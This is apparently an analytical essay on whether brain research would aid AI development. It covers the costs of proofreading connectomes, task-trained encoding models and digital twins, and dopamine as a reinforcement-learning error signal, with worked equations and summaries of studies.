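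Tracing errors that are rare in a small test accumulate over long distances. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons gives the example of a tracing error rate of 0.001%. If that is the chance of a mistake at each slice, and slices are 30 nanometres thick, an axon (a neuron's long output fibre) that runs straight for a millimetre crosses about 33,000 slices and has a 72% chance of being traced without a mistake. A straight one-centimetre axon crosses ten times as many slices, so its tracing will contain 3.3 mistakes on average and has less than a 4% chance of containing none.

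### What proofreading costs

Researchers published the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in October 2024. The automatic segmentation contained millions of errors, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. Correcting them took an estimated 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron, within Schons's range of 20 to 30. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* credits 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories and volunteers from the public.

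Mammalian neurons are much harder. Schons writes that a complex mouse neuron can easily take 40 hours or more. E11 Bio (2025) cites a project that needed years of human revision and over a million manual fixes, nearly 700 per neuron, to trace only about 1,500 mouse neurons. E11 Bio has an interest in stressing this problem because it is developing an alternative. Its researchers make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell without tracing the path between them.

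The research charity Wellcome estimated that proofreading a map of a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. Schons gives the study's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Given those figures, nobody would map a mouse brain until software could do most of the checking.

### Savings from newer systems

PATHFINDER, which researchers at Google and their partners released in 2025, starts with many small fragments that are unlikely to contain merges, then searches for the best way to join them. A network trained on proofread neurons scores the shape each join would produce, and the program rejects the join if that shape is not a plausible piece of neuron. A person checking the output can get through up to 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times the earlier estimate of about 800.

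A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres. With a 2,000-hour working year, proofreading all of it would take

5 × 10¹¹ / (800 × 2,000) ≈ 312,000 person-years

at the old rate, and

5 × 10¹¹ / (67,200 × 2,000) ≈ 3,700 person-years

at the new one. Spread over 70 million neurons, the average falls from about nine hours per neuron to about six minutes. Dividing the estimated $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, so proofreading would cost no more than imaging. It would still take over a hundred times as much labour as the fly brain did.

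The starting figure is uncertain. Wellcome's estimate is 100,000 person-years, but the old rate implies about three times that, and *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites the Wellcome study for a figure of 300,000. The 84-fold gain is also uncertain, because PATHFINDER's developers measured it on the axons in one sample of mouse cortex, and other regions might be harder to trace.

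MoGen itself is a smaller improvement, and shows how directly connectomics now draws on generative AI. The network that scores shapes needs examples of bad joins as well as good ones, and proofread tissue is scarce. Rieger and colleagues therefore trained a model to invent more, using flow matching, a technique from image generation. They represent a neuron fragment as a cloud of 8,192 points, x₁, and mix it with a cloud of random points, x₀:

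xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

The model learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. To make a new shape, it starts with random points and moves them step by step in the directions it predicts.

The team used only invented examples of bad joins. A slightly flawed copy of a bad join is still a bad join, whereas a flawed copy of a good neuron would train the scoring network to accept mistakes. Replacing 10% of the real bad joins with invented ones reduced the errors left by PATHFINDER from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon, a cut of 4.4%. Larger shares of invented data made the scoring network worse than it had been with real data alone. For a mouse brain, Rieger and colleagues calculate the saving as

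300,000 / 84 × 4.4% ≈ 157 person-years,

nearly five times the labour that went into proofreading the fly brain. In Google's announcement, Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, still describe human checking as the most time-consuming step.

Some corrections no longer need a person. *Autoproof (2025)* describes a tool used on the map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. When the tool ranked proposed joins, human reviewers could make 90% of the correct ones with 20% of the effort. It also examined a million stray fragments that nobody had looked at and found 200,000 joins reliable enough to accept automatically. These raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that people had already found most of the important joins.

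### Reading activity and behaviour

Recordings from living brains pose a similar problem, because an electrode picks up brief electrical spikes from several nearby neurons at once. Spike-sorting software groups the spikes by their shape and by how strongly they register on neighbouring electrodes, then treats each group as one neuron. It too can split one neuron into two groups or merge two neurons into one. Schons estimates that Neuralink's brain implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, can distinguish 300 to 1,200 neurons this way. The result is harder to check than a wiring map because researchers usually have no picture of the cells that produced the spikes.

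Pose tracking turns video of an animal's movements into numbers that researchers can relate to the activity of its neurons. Researchers mark the animal's paws, joints or nose in a few hundred frames, and a network learns to find them in the rest. DeepLabCut, a widely used program from 2018, adapted a network that engineers had built to locate human joints in photographs. But Schons reports that a crawling worm twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow, and that the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

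### Data that do not fit together

Better software cannot recover information that nobody recorded. *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, an essay in the 2026 series *The Transmitter's AI in neuroscience*, illustrates the problem with a routine measurement. To record a cell's voltage, researchers often use a fine glass tube filled with salt solution. A small voltage arises where this solution meets the fluid around the cell, and unless researchers correct for it, the reading is off by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories make the correction and others don't, and many papers don't mention it. Some of the channels that make a neuron fire open only within a narrow range of voltages, so a model built from a mix of corrected and uncorrected readings can be systematically wrong about when the neuron fires.

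Many AI researchers expect that a large enough model will learn to allow for such differences, as language models do with messy text from the web. According to the essay, this does work in some areas of biology, but only if the data include enough information about methods and the experimental conditions overlap. If one laboratory always records young mice in warm fluid and another always records old mice in cool fluid, no amount of data from the two will separate the effect of age from that of temperature. One group's accuracy in matching new recordings to known types of neuron rose from 48% to 81% when it took account of the methods behind thousands of published measurements.

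The essay's writer used to direct an international body for neuroscience data standards and founded a company that sells data management, so he has a professional and financial interest in this conclusion. But his main examples support it. The MICrONS consortium, which recorded and mapped the same piece of mouse cortex, planned from the start how the two kinds of data would fit together.

This problem affects models that combine many laboratories' measurements more than it affects a connectome, which usually comes from a single animal and one set of procedures. But a connectome can miss the effects of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. Jain and Lichtman point out that these chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves, often without any structural change visible under a standard microscope. AI may partly fill this gap, since neural networks have begun to infer cell types and some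 molecular features from the texture and shape of cells in the images.

### What AI gained from brain mapping

Most of the methods in these tools came from elsewhere in AI. Flood-filling networks use shortcut connections between layers, which other researchers had developed for recognising objects in photographs. MoGen adapts a general-purpose generator of 3D shapes. Rieger and colleagues improved it by giving it the positions of each point's nearest neighbours, an idea they describe as already well established in work on 3D shapes.

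One possible counterexample is a 2007 network for tracing neurons, among the first of its kind. Januszewski and colleagues note that it consisted entirely of convolutional layers, a design that researchers working on other kinds of image began to use more recently. Those researchers did not necessarily take the idea from connectomics.

The U-Net is a stronger case. Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced this network design in 2015 for biomedical images, and one of its first tests was to outline neurons in electron microscope pictures. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages to capture its overall layout, then enlarges it again, copying in fine detail from each earlier stage. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion used a U-Net to turn random noise into pictures.

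Brain mapping therefore helped produce at least one method that became important in general AI, the U-Net. But the U-Net did not depend on any discovery about how brains work. Neuroscientists supplied a difficult image-processing problem and a public test for solutions, and researchers studying tumours or satellite photographs could do the same. The spillover objection is about knowledge of the brain, and there is little sign that these tools pass such knowledge to AI developers.

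They do make it cheaper to acquire. Once a mouse connectome costs hundreds of millions of dollars instead of many billions, a government or a large company could pay for one. But Schons expects AI to speed up emulation research less than it speeds up software, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged. Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, while recordings of single cells still cover only a small part of those brains. Researchers may therefore have the complete wiring of a mouse brain long before they know what most of its neurons do.

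## How trained networks serve as models of the brain

To predict what makes a neuron fire, which a wiring map does not show, neuroscientists increasingly use task-trained networks. These networks learn a task, such as recognising objects, before researchers compare them with the brain. AI developers already have such networks, so the risk of spillover depends partly on how much of the brain the networks capture and what they leave out.

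### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts recorded brain activity from a stimulus. Researchers usually build one from a task-trained network in five steps:

1. They train a network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, without using any brain data.
2. They show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, and record the activity of the artificial units and of the animal's neurons.
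3. Using some of the pictures, they fit a linear map from the units to each neuron. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activities of the units, the predicted response is ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the fit determines b and the weights w.
4. They fix these values, predict the neuron's responses to pictures they had held back, and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.
5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much the recordings vary between repeats.

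Suppose a network has only two units, and the fit for one neuron gives b = 5, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1. If a new picture produces activities of 2 and 3 in the units, the model predicts 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 spikes per second.

The last step is necessary because neural responses are noisy, and even a perfect model could not match the recordings exactly. Researchers reduce the problem by showing each picture n times and averaging. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for such averages as

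ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n)),

where S is the variance in the neuron's true response from picture to picture and N is the variance from repeat to repeat. If S is 16, N is 90 and n is 10, the ceiling is √(16/25) = 0.8. A model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6 then scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Some researchers instead report squared correlations as a share of the variance that a model could explain. The same model would then score 0.36/0.64, or 56%. Readers therefore learn little from a published score without knowing which convention it follows.

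Researchers can't observe S and N directly, so they estimate the ceiling from the recordings. Maier and colleagues find that each of the common methods underestimates the ceiling in different circumstances. Dividing by too low a ceiling inflates the score, which makes a model look closer to complete than it is.

### Vision and language

The method became popular through work on inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques and 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, in varied positions and sizes and against unrelated backgrounds.

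The team then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same pictures. Networks that categorised the objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks that a search program had selected for good categorisation. The best categorisers predicted IT responses as well as networks selected directly for predicting them.

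Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that categorised objects as well as people did. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below accounted for 51.7% in V4. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every picture predicted IT less well, so shared categories alone could not explain the match. The team used neural data only to fit the final linear weights. The results suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped both the network and the brain, and that progress in computer vision would also give neuroscientists better brain models.

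Brain-Score publicly ranked networks on such comparisons. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the overall score as the mean of four parts: how well a network predicts V4, how well it predicts IT, how closely its choices match people's, and how well it predicts when IT distinguishes an object's category. Anyone could submit a network, so neuroscientists could test new designs from computer vision soon after engineers released them.

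Researchers later applied the method to language. The brain's language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly to sentences and much less to music or arithmetic. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) credits three groups with establishing, in 2021 and 2022, that the internal activity of language models predicts activity in this network. One of these groups found that the models' middle layers predict it best. Another team later used a language model to produce sentences that drove or suppressed activity in the language network. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team used the model to control brain activity.

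The match still has limits. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) points out that language models also learn patterns outside ordinary human language, such as where lines of text break.

### When better AI stopped giving better brain models

The link between recognising objects and predicting neurons did not hold for later, more accurate networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared many networks' Brain-Score results with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks also predicted IT better, and the best explained about half of the neural variance. Above that level, the fit to IT declined as accuracy rose.

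Brain-Score accepts networks whose training is unknown, so the team repeated the test on hundreds of networks from a public library. This time the recordings came from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes. 111 of the networks recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better, but the most accurate networks again matched IT less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 design.

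Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newest networks get the right answers in a different way than people do. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that they thought identified the object. The team compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement was highest for a moderately accurate network, for which the pixels accounted for about half of the variation in people's marks, and it fell steeply among more accurate networks. Some of those relied on background textures or labels in the picture.

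These comparisons used networks that other people had trained, which differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training pictures. They measured the fit to four visual areas, and separately measured behavioural fit, meaning whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. The trends were

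neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. According to these formulas, raising the computation a hundredfold, from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, improves neural fit only from 0.42 to 0.45, while behavioural fit goes from 0.39 to 0.54. However much computation developers add, neural fit never passes 0.48. That figure is an average of normalised correlations over four areas, so its resemblance to the 48.5% of IT variance in the 2014 study is a coincidence.

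Adding training pictures improved the match to the brain more than enlarging the networks did. The choice of design mattered mainly when pictures were scarce. Convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well even before training, and networks with feedback connections did so early on, but other designs caught up with enough data. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold far beyond the scales they tested, and that they tried few designs closely based on biology.

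The two studies disagree about whether neural fit declines or only levels off, but either result contradicts the expectation that progress in computer vision would keep improving models of the brain. Yamins and colleagues, Brain-Score's IT test, and Gokce and Schrimpf all relied on the same recordings from 168 IT sites, which weakens the evidence because any peculiarity of those sites or the pictures shown would affect all three. Linsley and colleagues used a second set of monkey recordings, which makes it less likely that such a peculiarity explains the whole pattern.

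Language models show a similar plateau much earlier in their development. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each at 34 points during its training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' fit to the brain's language network hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off. Larger models did not reliably fit better when the team compared equal numbers of units.

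The timing suggests that the language network and the models have grammar in common. The models' scores on tests of grammar also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens, while their scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Early in training, models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, but this relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens. A 2026 study, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, supports the connection with grammar. As a model trains, it becomes better at predicting activity in the left side of the brain than in the right, and this difference follows its knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than its ability to use language in the world. The pattern held in English, French and Chinese.

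AlKhamissi and colleagues describe language models as outgrowing the human language network, which is only one part of the brain. People with damage confined to the language areas lose language but can still reason and do mathematics, so other areas must support those abilities. A model that learns to reason might therefore resemble those other areas more, even though its fit to the language network stays flat. The models in the study were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

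### Newer evidence on both sides

Maier and colleagues, whose team includes Schrimpf, see no plateau. They write that brain scores have risen steadily over the past five years, partly because networks and training data have grown. Their statement covers vision, hearing and language together, so scores could rise overall even if the fit to single neurons in IT does not improve.

Recent AI does better in tests that use video. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with functional MRI (fMRI) scans of ten people watching more than a thousand three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 family, released in 2025, had the highest overall scores. These networks learn without labels, by predicting hidden parts of a video. For most visual areas, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity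 did.

This is evidence against a general divergence between AI and the brain. Classifying still photographs may no longer be a useful training task for brain models, while predicting what happens in a video still is. But fMRI measures blood oxygen, and each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons. A network could match these averages and still mispredict the activity of individual neurons, which electrodes can record.

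*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, another 2026 study, shows how the choice of layer can create a false plateau. It concerns decoding, the reverse of encoding, in which a program tries to identify what a person saw from their brain signals. Larger networks consistently did better when researchers matched the signals to a vision network's best intermediate layer, but did not reliably help when they used the final layer. The choice of layer probably does not explain the plateaus in monkey vision, however, because Linsley and colleagues and Gokce and Schrimpf had already chosen layers by how well they fitted the brain.

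### Digital twins

A digital twin is a network trained on recordings from a particular brain area to predict that area's responses to new stimuli. Unlike a task-trained network, it learns its internal features from the brain data. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is a prominent example. The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice while the animals watched natural videos and could run on a treadmill.

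Their network has four parts:

- **Perspective** uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what image reached its retina.
- **Modulation** turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of the animal's state, since an alert mouse's visual cortex responds differently.
- **The core**, by far the largest part, combines convolutional layers with a recurrent network that retains information from earlier frames. It outputs 512 features for each location in the image.
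- **Readout** chooses one location for each neuron and weights the features there.

If h is the list of 512 features at the neuron's location and w is the neuron's list of weights, the predicted response is

r = exp(h · w + b).

The exponential keeps the prediction, r, positive, as a firing rate must be. During training, the program adjusts all four parts together to minimise the sum of r − y log r over neurons and moments, where y is the recorded response. Each term is smallest when the prediction equals the recorded response.

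Wang and colleagues trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the network to four new mice. Networks with the shared core reached a median score above 0.65, after correction for noise, using less than 30 minutes of video per new mouse, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

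The twins also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus they had not been trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting stripes. The team could therefore run experiments on a twin and check the results in the animal. For the 11% of neurons that responded most selectively to edges at a particular angle, the twin's estimate of that angle typically differed from the measured angle by 4 degrees.

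The most important result for emulation research came from the MICrONS mouse, because researchers had both recorded and mapped its visual cortex. The twin had no access to the map, but its 512 readout weights for each neuron carried information about that neuron's anatomy. From the weights alone, a simple classifier identified a neuron's visual area (out of four) with 68% accuracy and its cell type (out of 11) with 32% accuracy, compared with 25% and 9% by chance. In a companion study, the weights also helped predict which neurons had synapses with each other, beyond what their physical closeness could explain. A twin can thus add some information about function to a connectome, although the twin covers only part of the mouse visual system, and only while the animal watches passively.

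A digital twin is a simulation, not an emulation, because its virtual neurons all read from the shared core instead of sending signals to one another as the mouse's neurons do.

The twin's design came almost entirely from AI. Its convolutional and recurrent parts are standard, and its makers took from language and image models the idea of one large network that adapts to many uses. When they added a transformer's attention mechanism, accuracy hardly changed with the full data and fell when data were scarce. They attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset. Building the twin therefore gave AI developers no new network design.

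Models of human brain responses are built even more directly from AI. The Algonauts challenge, a public contest to predict activity across the whole human brain, has moved from still images to films with sound and speech, according to Höfling and colleagues. TRIBE, a 2025 model for this task by Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta, learns to combine the internal activity of existing AI models for text, audio and video to predict fMRI activity.

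### What a high score fails to establish

An encoding model can predict brain responses well because the fitting is flexible. A linear map can combine a network's units in any proportions, so it can often predict the responses even if the network organises the relevant information quite differently from the brain. Testing on new stimuli guards against fitting noise but does not remove this flexibility.

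*System identification of neural systems* (2023) demonstrates the problem on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. Very different network designs received almost the same score, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks with known V1 properties built in did clearly better. If a transformer and a convolutional network predict IT equally well, the score cannot show which of them works more like IT.

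A model's score also depends heavily on how researchers choose the test stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared two ways of splitting a set of passages on 24 topics. The easier split allowed sentences from the same passage to appear in both the fitting data and the test data. When the researchers held back whole topics instead, the scores of trained models halved. Even then, models with random weights scored about half as high as trained ones, apparently because they combine information from several words. Part of a high score may therefore reflect a network's architecture rather than anything it has learned about language.

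Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. Activity in one brain area predicts activity in some other areas well and in others badly, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A network layer that resembles a brain area should show the same pattern when it is used to predict the other areas. Layers from top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks with nearly equal ordinary scores differed sharply on it. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which used scans of eight people who looked at the same photographs, similarly concludes that a good overall score can hide which parts of the brain's response a network misses.

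Critics also object that an encoding model replaces one black box, such as the visual cortex, with another, a network whose millions of weights nobody understands. Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish a tool, which only has to predict well, from a model of how the brain computes, which needs stronger evidence. For most of the networks discussed here, the evidence only supports calling them tools.

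The replacement is still useful because researchers can inspect every unit of an artificial network, switch parts off and repeat an experiment without limit. Linsley and colleagues cite work on the salamander retina in which other researchers trained networks to predict the cells' responses and, by examining the networks' units, arrived at explanations of how the retina anticipates motion. The retina is a small circuit, but this work shows that a digital twin can help researchers understand the cells they record from, which the spillover objection requires. It is uncertain whether the same approach works for the cortex.

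### What the divergence could mean for spillover

If networks improve at a task while their resemblance to the brain stalls or declines, one explanation is that AI no longer needs the brain as a template. Object recognition results support this. More than a hundred networks reached human accuracy without having the best fit to IT, and in the controlled experiments networks made increasingly human-like choices while their neural fit levelled off. The properties of the neurons that the networks fail to capture therefore seem unnecessary for that kind of behaviour.

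Yamins and colleagues had already found a hint of this in 2014. Their network missed about half of the explainable variance at single sites, but across all the sites together it reproduced almost perfectly which pictures evoked similar responses in IT. They suggested that much of the missing variance might be irrelevant to recognising objects. If so, a more exact description of IT would give AI developers details they could not use. That would count against step 3 of the spillover objection, the claim that brain research would add something AI lacks.

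A network's resemblance to the brain can matter for its performance. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to lose their fit to brain recordings, and these models then did worse on linguistic tests than comparable models that kept it. But ordinary language models learn these useful features from text alone, so developers did not need brain data to find them.

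The other explanation is that brains do something current AI does not. Linsley and colleagues favour a version of this, arguing that the newest networks reach high accuracy through strategies unlike those evolution produced, and that better models will need training closer to an animal's experience of exploring changing scenes. A network that identifies an object by its background will fail when the background changes, so a strategy closer to the brain's might also be more reliable. When the team trained networks to attend to the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks fit IT better and responded to adversarial changes more like people do.

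The evidence favours the view that AI doesn't need ideas from the brain to recognise objects in photographs. It is much weaker for other abilities, because the tests cover so little of what brains do. The monkeys in the 2014 study saw each picture for a tenth of a second, and the mice watched videos without having to respond. Hardly any of these tests involve learning a new skill from a few examples, planning, or remembering an event for years.

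Encoding models also compare the features that a network and a brain have learned, not how they learned them. Two systems can learn similar features through different learning rules, and the same rule can produce different features from different experience. A high score therefore does not show that AI has already found the cortex's learning algorithm, and a low score does not show that the cortex has a better one.

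## How AI algorithms become hypotheses about the brain

To compare how networks and brains learn, researchers take an algorithm that engineers invented, work out what neurons would do if a brain ran it, and look for that pattern in brain recordings. The spillover objection depends on whether the result then improves the algorithm. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick point out in *AI and Neuroscience* (2017) that a match can raise developers' confidence in an algorithm, but the match alone adds nothing to the algorithm itself.

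### Dopamine as an error signal

The most successful hypothesis of this kind came from temporal-difference learning, Sutton and Barto's method for learning from rewards. The method's error at each step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

or reward plus discounted next value minus current value. Suppose a monkey learns that a light comes just before a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and assume that the monkey expects nothing before the light or after the juice. The table compares the calculated error with the typical response of dopamine neurons.

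| Moment | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, the juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| After training, the light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst of firing |
| After training, the juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| After training, the juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause in firing |

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send fibres to many other areas. By the early 1990s neuroscientists knew that these cells were involved in reward, but they struggled to explain why the responses changed as an animal learned a task. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, recount that in the mid-1990s a few researchers who followed both AI and neuroscience recognised the temporal-difference error in the recordings. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review, describes a later, closer test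 of the match, in which monkeys worked through a task with several steps and a different chance of reward at each. The neurons' responses closely followed the error calculated for each step.

Recent work has begun to explain how a circuit could do the subtraction. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on mouse experiments by Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The team used light to activate one type of neuron in the striatum, the main target of the dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet. The burst reflects the current input, and the quiet reflects delayed inhibition, which subtracts the input from a moment before. The result approximates γV(s′) − V(s). Untrained mice showed the same pattern, so the circuit seems to be in place before any learning.

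Not everyone accepts that dopamine neurons signal this error. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed that they signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. His model also subtracts the value of the previous state from the value of the current one, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Namboodiri says the circuit experiments do not entirely rule out his model. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, a 2025 review, discusses how dopamine neurons may also help animals learn associations unrelated to value. Uchida agrees that animals learn about rewards in other ways too.

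However that debate ends, AI developers did not need evidence from the brain to use temporal-difference learning. Gerald Tesauro trained a strong backgammon program with it in 1992, before anyone had linked the method to dopamine.

### From one prediction to many

Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates only the average reward. If one smell predicts 4 microlitres of water and another predicts either 2 or 6 with equal probability, both get a value of 4. In distributional reinforcement learning, which DeepMind researchers combined with deep networks in 2017, the program learns the possible rewards and their probabilities.

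One version needs only a small change to the older method. Many units each keep their own prediction Vᵢ, calculate their own error δᵢ, and adjust by different amounts for good and bad surprises:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ otherwise.

A unit's prediction settles where its upward and downward adjustments balance. For rewards of 2 or 6, that happens when

α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2),

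which gives V = 2 + 4τ, where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻).

A unit that reacts equally to both kinds of surprise has a τ of 0.5 and predicts 4, the average. One that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones has a τ of 0.75 and predicts 5. One with the opposite bias predicts 3. Researchers call these units optimistic and pessimistic, although neither predicts a value outside the range of actual rewards. If the reward is always 4, every unit predicts 4, so the spread of the predictions shows how uncertain the reward is.

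The change also leads to a prediction that neuroscientists can test. If an animal has learned to expect either 2 or 6 microlitres of water and receives 4, the pessimistic unit's error is +1 and the optimistic unit's is −1. The same drop of water should therefore excite some dopamine neurons and inhibit others.

Engineers had adopted distributional reinforcement learning because it worked. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, report that it can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. Their program for Atari games had 200 predictors. Researchers are still studying why the method helps, but one likely reason is that a network learns more useful internal features when it has to predict a range of outcomes.

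### The 2020 test in mice

Most of the team worked at DeepMind, whose researchers had developed the method, so they had an interest in finding it in the brain. They reanalysed recordings that Uchida's laboratory had already made. The mice carried a gene that made their dopamine neurons fire in response to light, so the experimenters could be sure they were recording from dopamine neurons.

In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, Dabney and colleagues found the reversal point, the amount above which the cell fired more than usual and below which it fired less. Reversal points differed between cells, whereas the older theory predicts that they should be about the same. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 cells significantly above baseline and pushed 10 significantly below it. In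 the mouse with the most recorded cells, firing went up in six of 16 cells and down in five. Noise could not easily explain the variation, because reversal points estimated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58.

In another task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some dopamine neurons were optimistic, responding to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% one. Others were pessimistic and responded to it more as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and nine significantly pessimistic, when chance alone would produce about three in total. Neighbouring neurons that are thought to supply the dopamine cells with their predictions varied in the same way.

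Differences between cells could have many causes, so it is more telling that cells with a higher τ also had higher reversal points, as the equations require. Dabney and colleagues estimated τ for each cell by comparing how steeply its firing changed above and below the reversal point. By treating the cells as a set of predictors, they also reconstructed the approximate shape of the reward distribution the mice had experienced.

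The samples were small, and the experimenters recorded most of the cells in different sessions. If a mouse's mood had changed from day to day, that would have made some of its cells look optimistic and others pessimistic. But the team found no relation between a cell's optimism and how eagerly the mouse licked before the water came. They also found the same diversity among several cells recorded at once in one mouse.

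Other researchers had seen signs of this diversity, but they usually averaged it away or attributed it to measurement error, and one early paper mentioned it only in a footnote. An idea from AI made existing recordings informative, which fits Gershman's argument that nobody finds a principle in neural data without knowing what to look for.

### Follow-up experiments

If dopamine neurons teach a range of predictions, the striatum should store that range. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for it in mice in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2025. The mice learned that two odours meant no water, two meant exactly 4 microlitres, and two meant either 2 or 6. The last two pairs predicted the same average amount of water, and the mice licked equally for both, so differences in neural activity between them were unlikely to come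 from movement or preference.

The team recorded 13,997 striatal neurons from 12 mice. Two odours with the same reward distribution produced more similar activity than two odours with the same average reward but different distributions. A classifier trained to distinguish a fixed-reward odour from a variable-reward one also did better than chance on the other pair, which it had never seen. However, fewer single neurons tracked reward variability than the cells' responses to particular smells would predict, so the evidence depends on patterns across the whole population.

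Lowet and colleagues then destroyed dopamine neurons that supply one side of the striatum in five mice before training. The striatum on that side still distinguished rewarded odours from unrewarded ones, but it separated fixed from variable rewards less well. This supports the idea that the striatum learns the distribution of rewards through dopamine. The older theory, in which it learns the average reward through dopamine, doesn't readily explain why the damaged side could still tell rewarded odours from unrewarded ones. The team suggests that some dopamine neurons survived, that the average reached the damaged side from elsewhere in the brain, or that animals can learn the average without dopamine.

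Unlike the original algorithm, the striatum has two main cell types, D1 and D2, whose synapses change in opposite directions in response to dopamine. In the team's model, D1 cells learn more from good surprises and represent the upper end of the reward distribution, while D2 cells learn more from bad ones and represent the lower end. When the researchers switched each type on or off with light, changes in the mice's licking fitted this model and one closely related model better than the others they tried.

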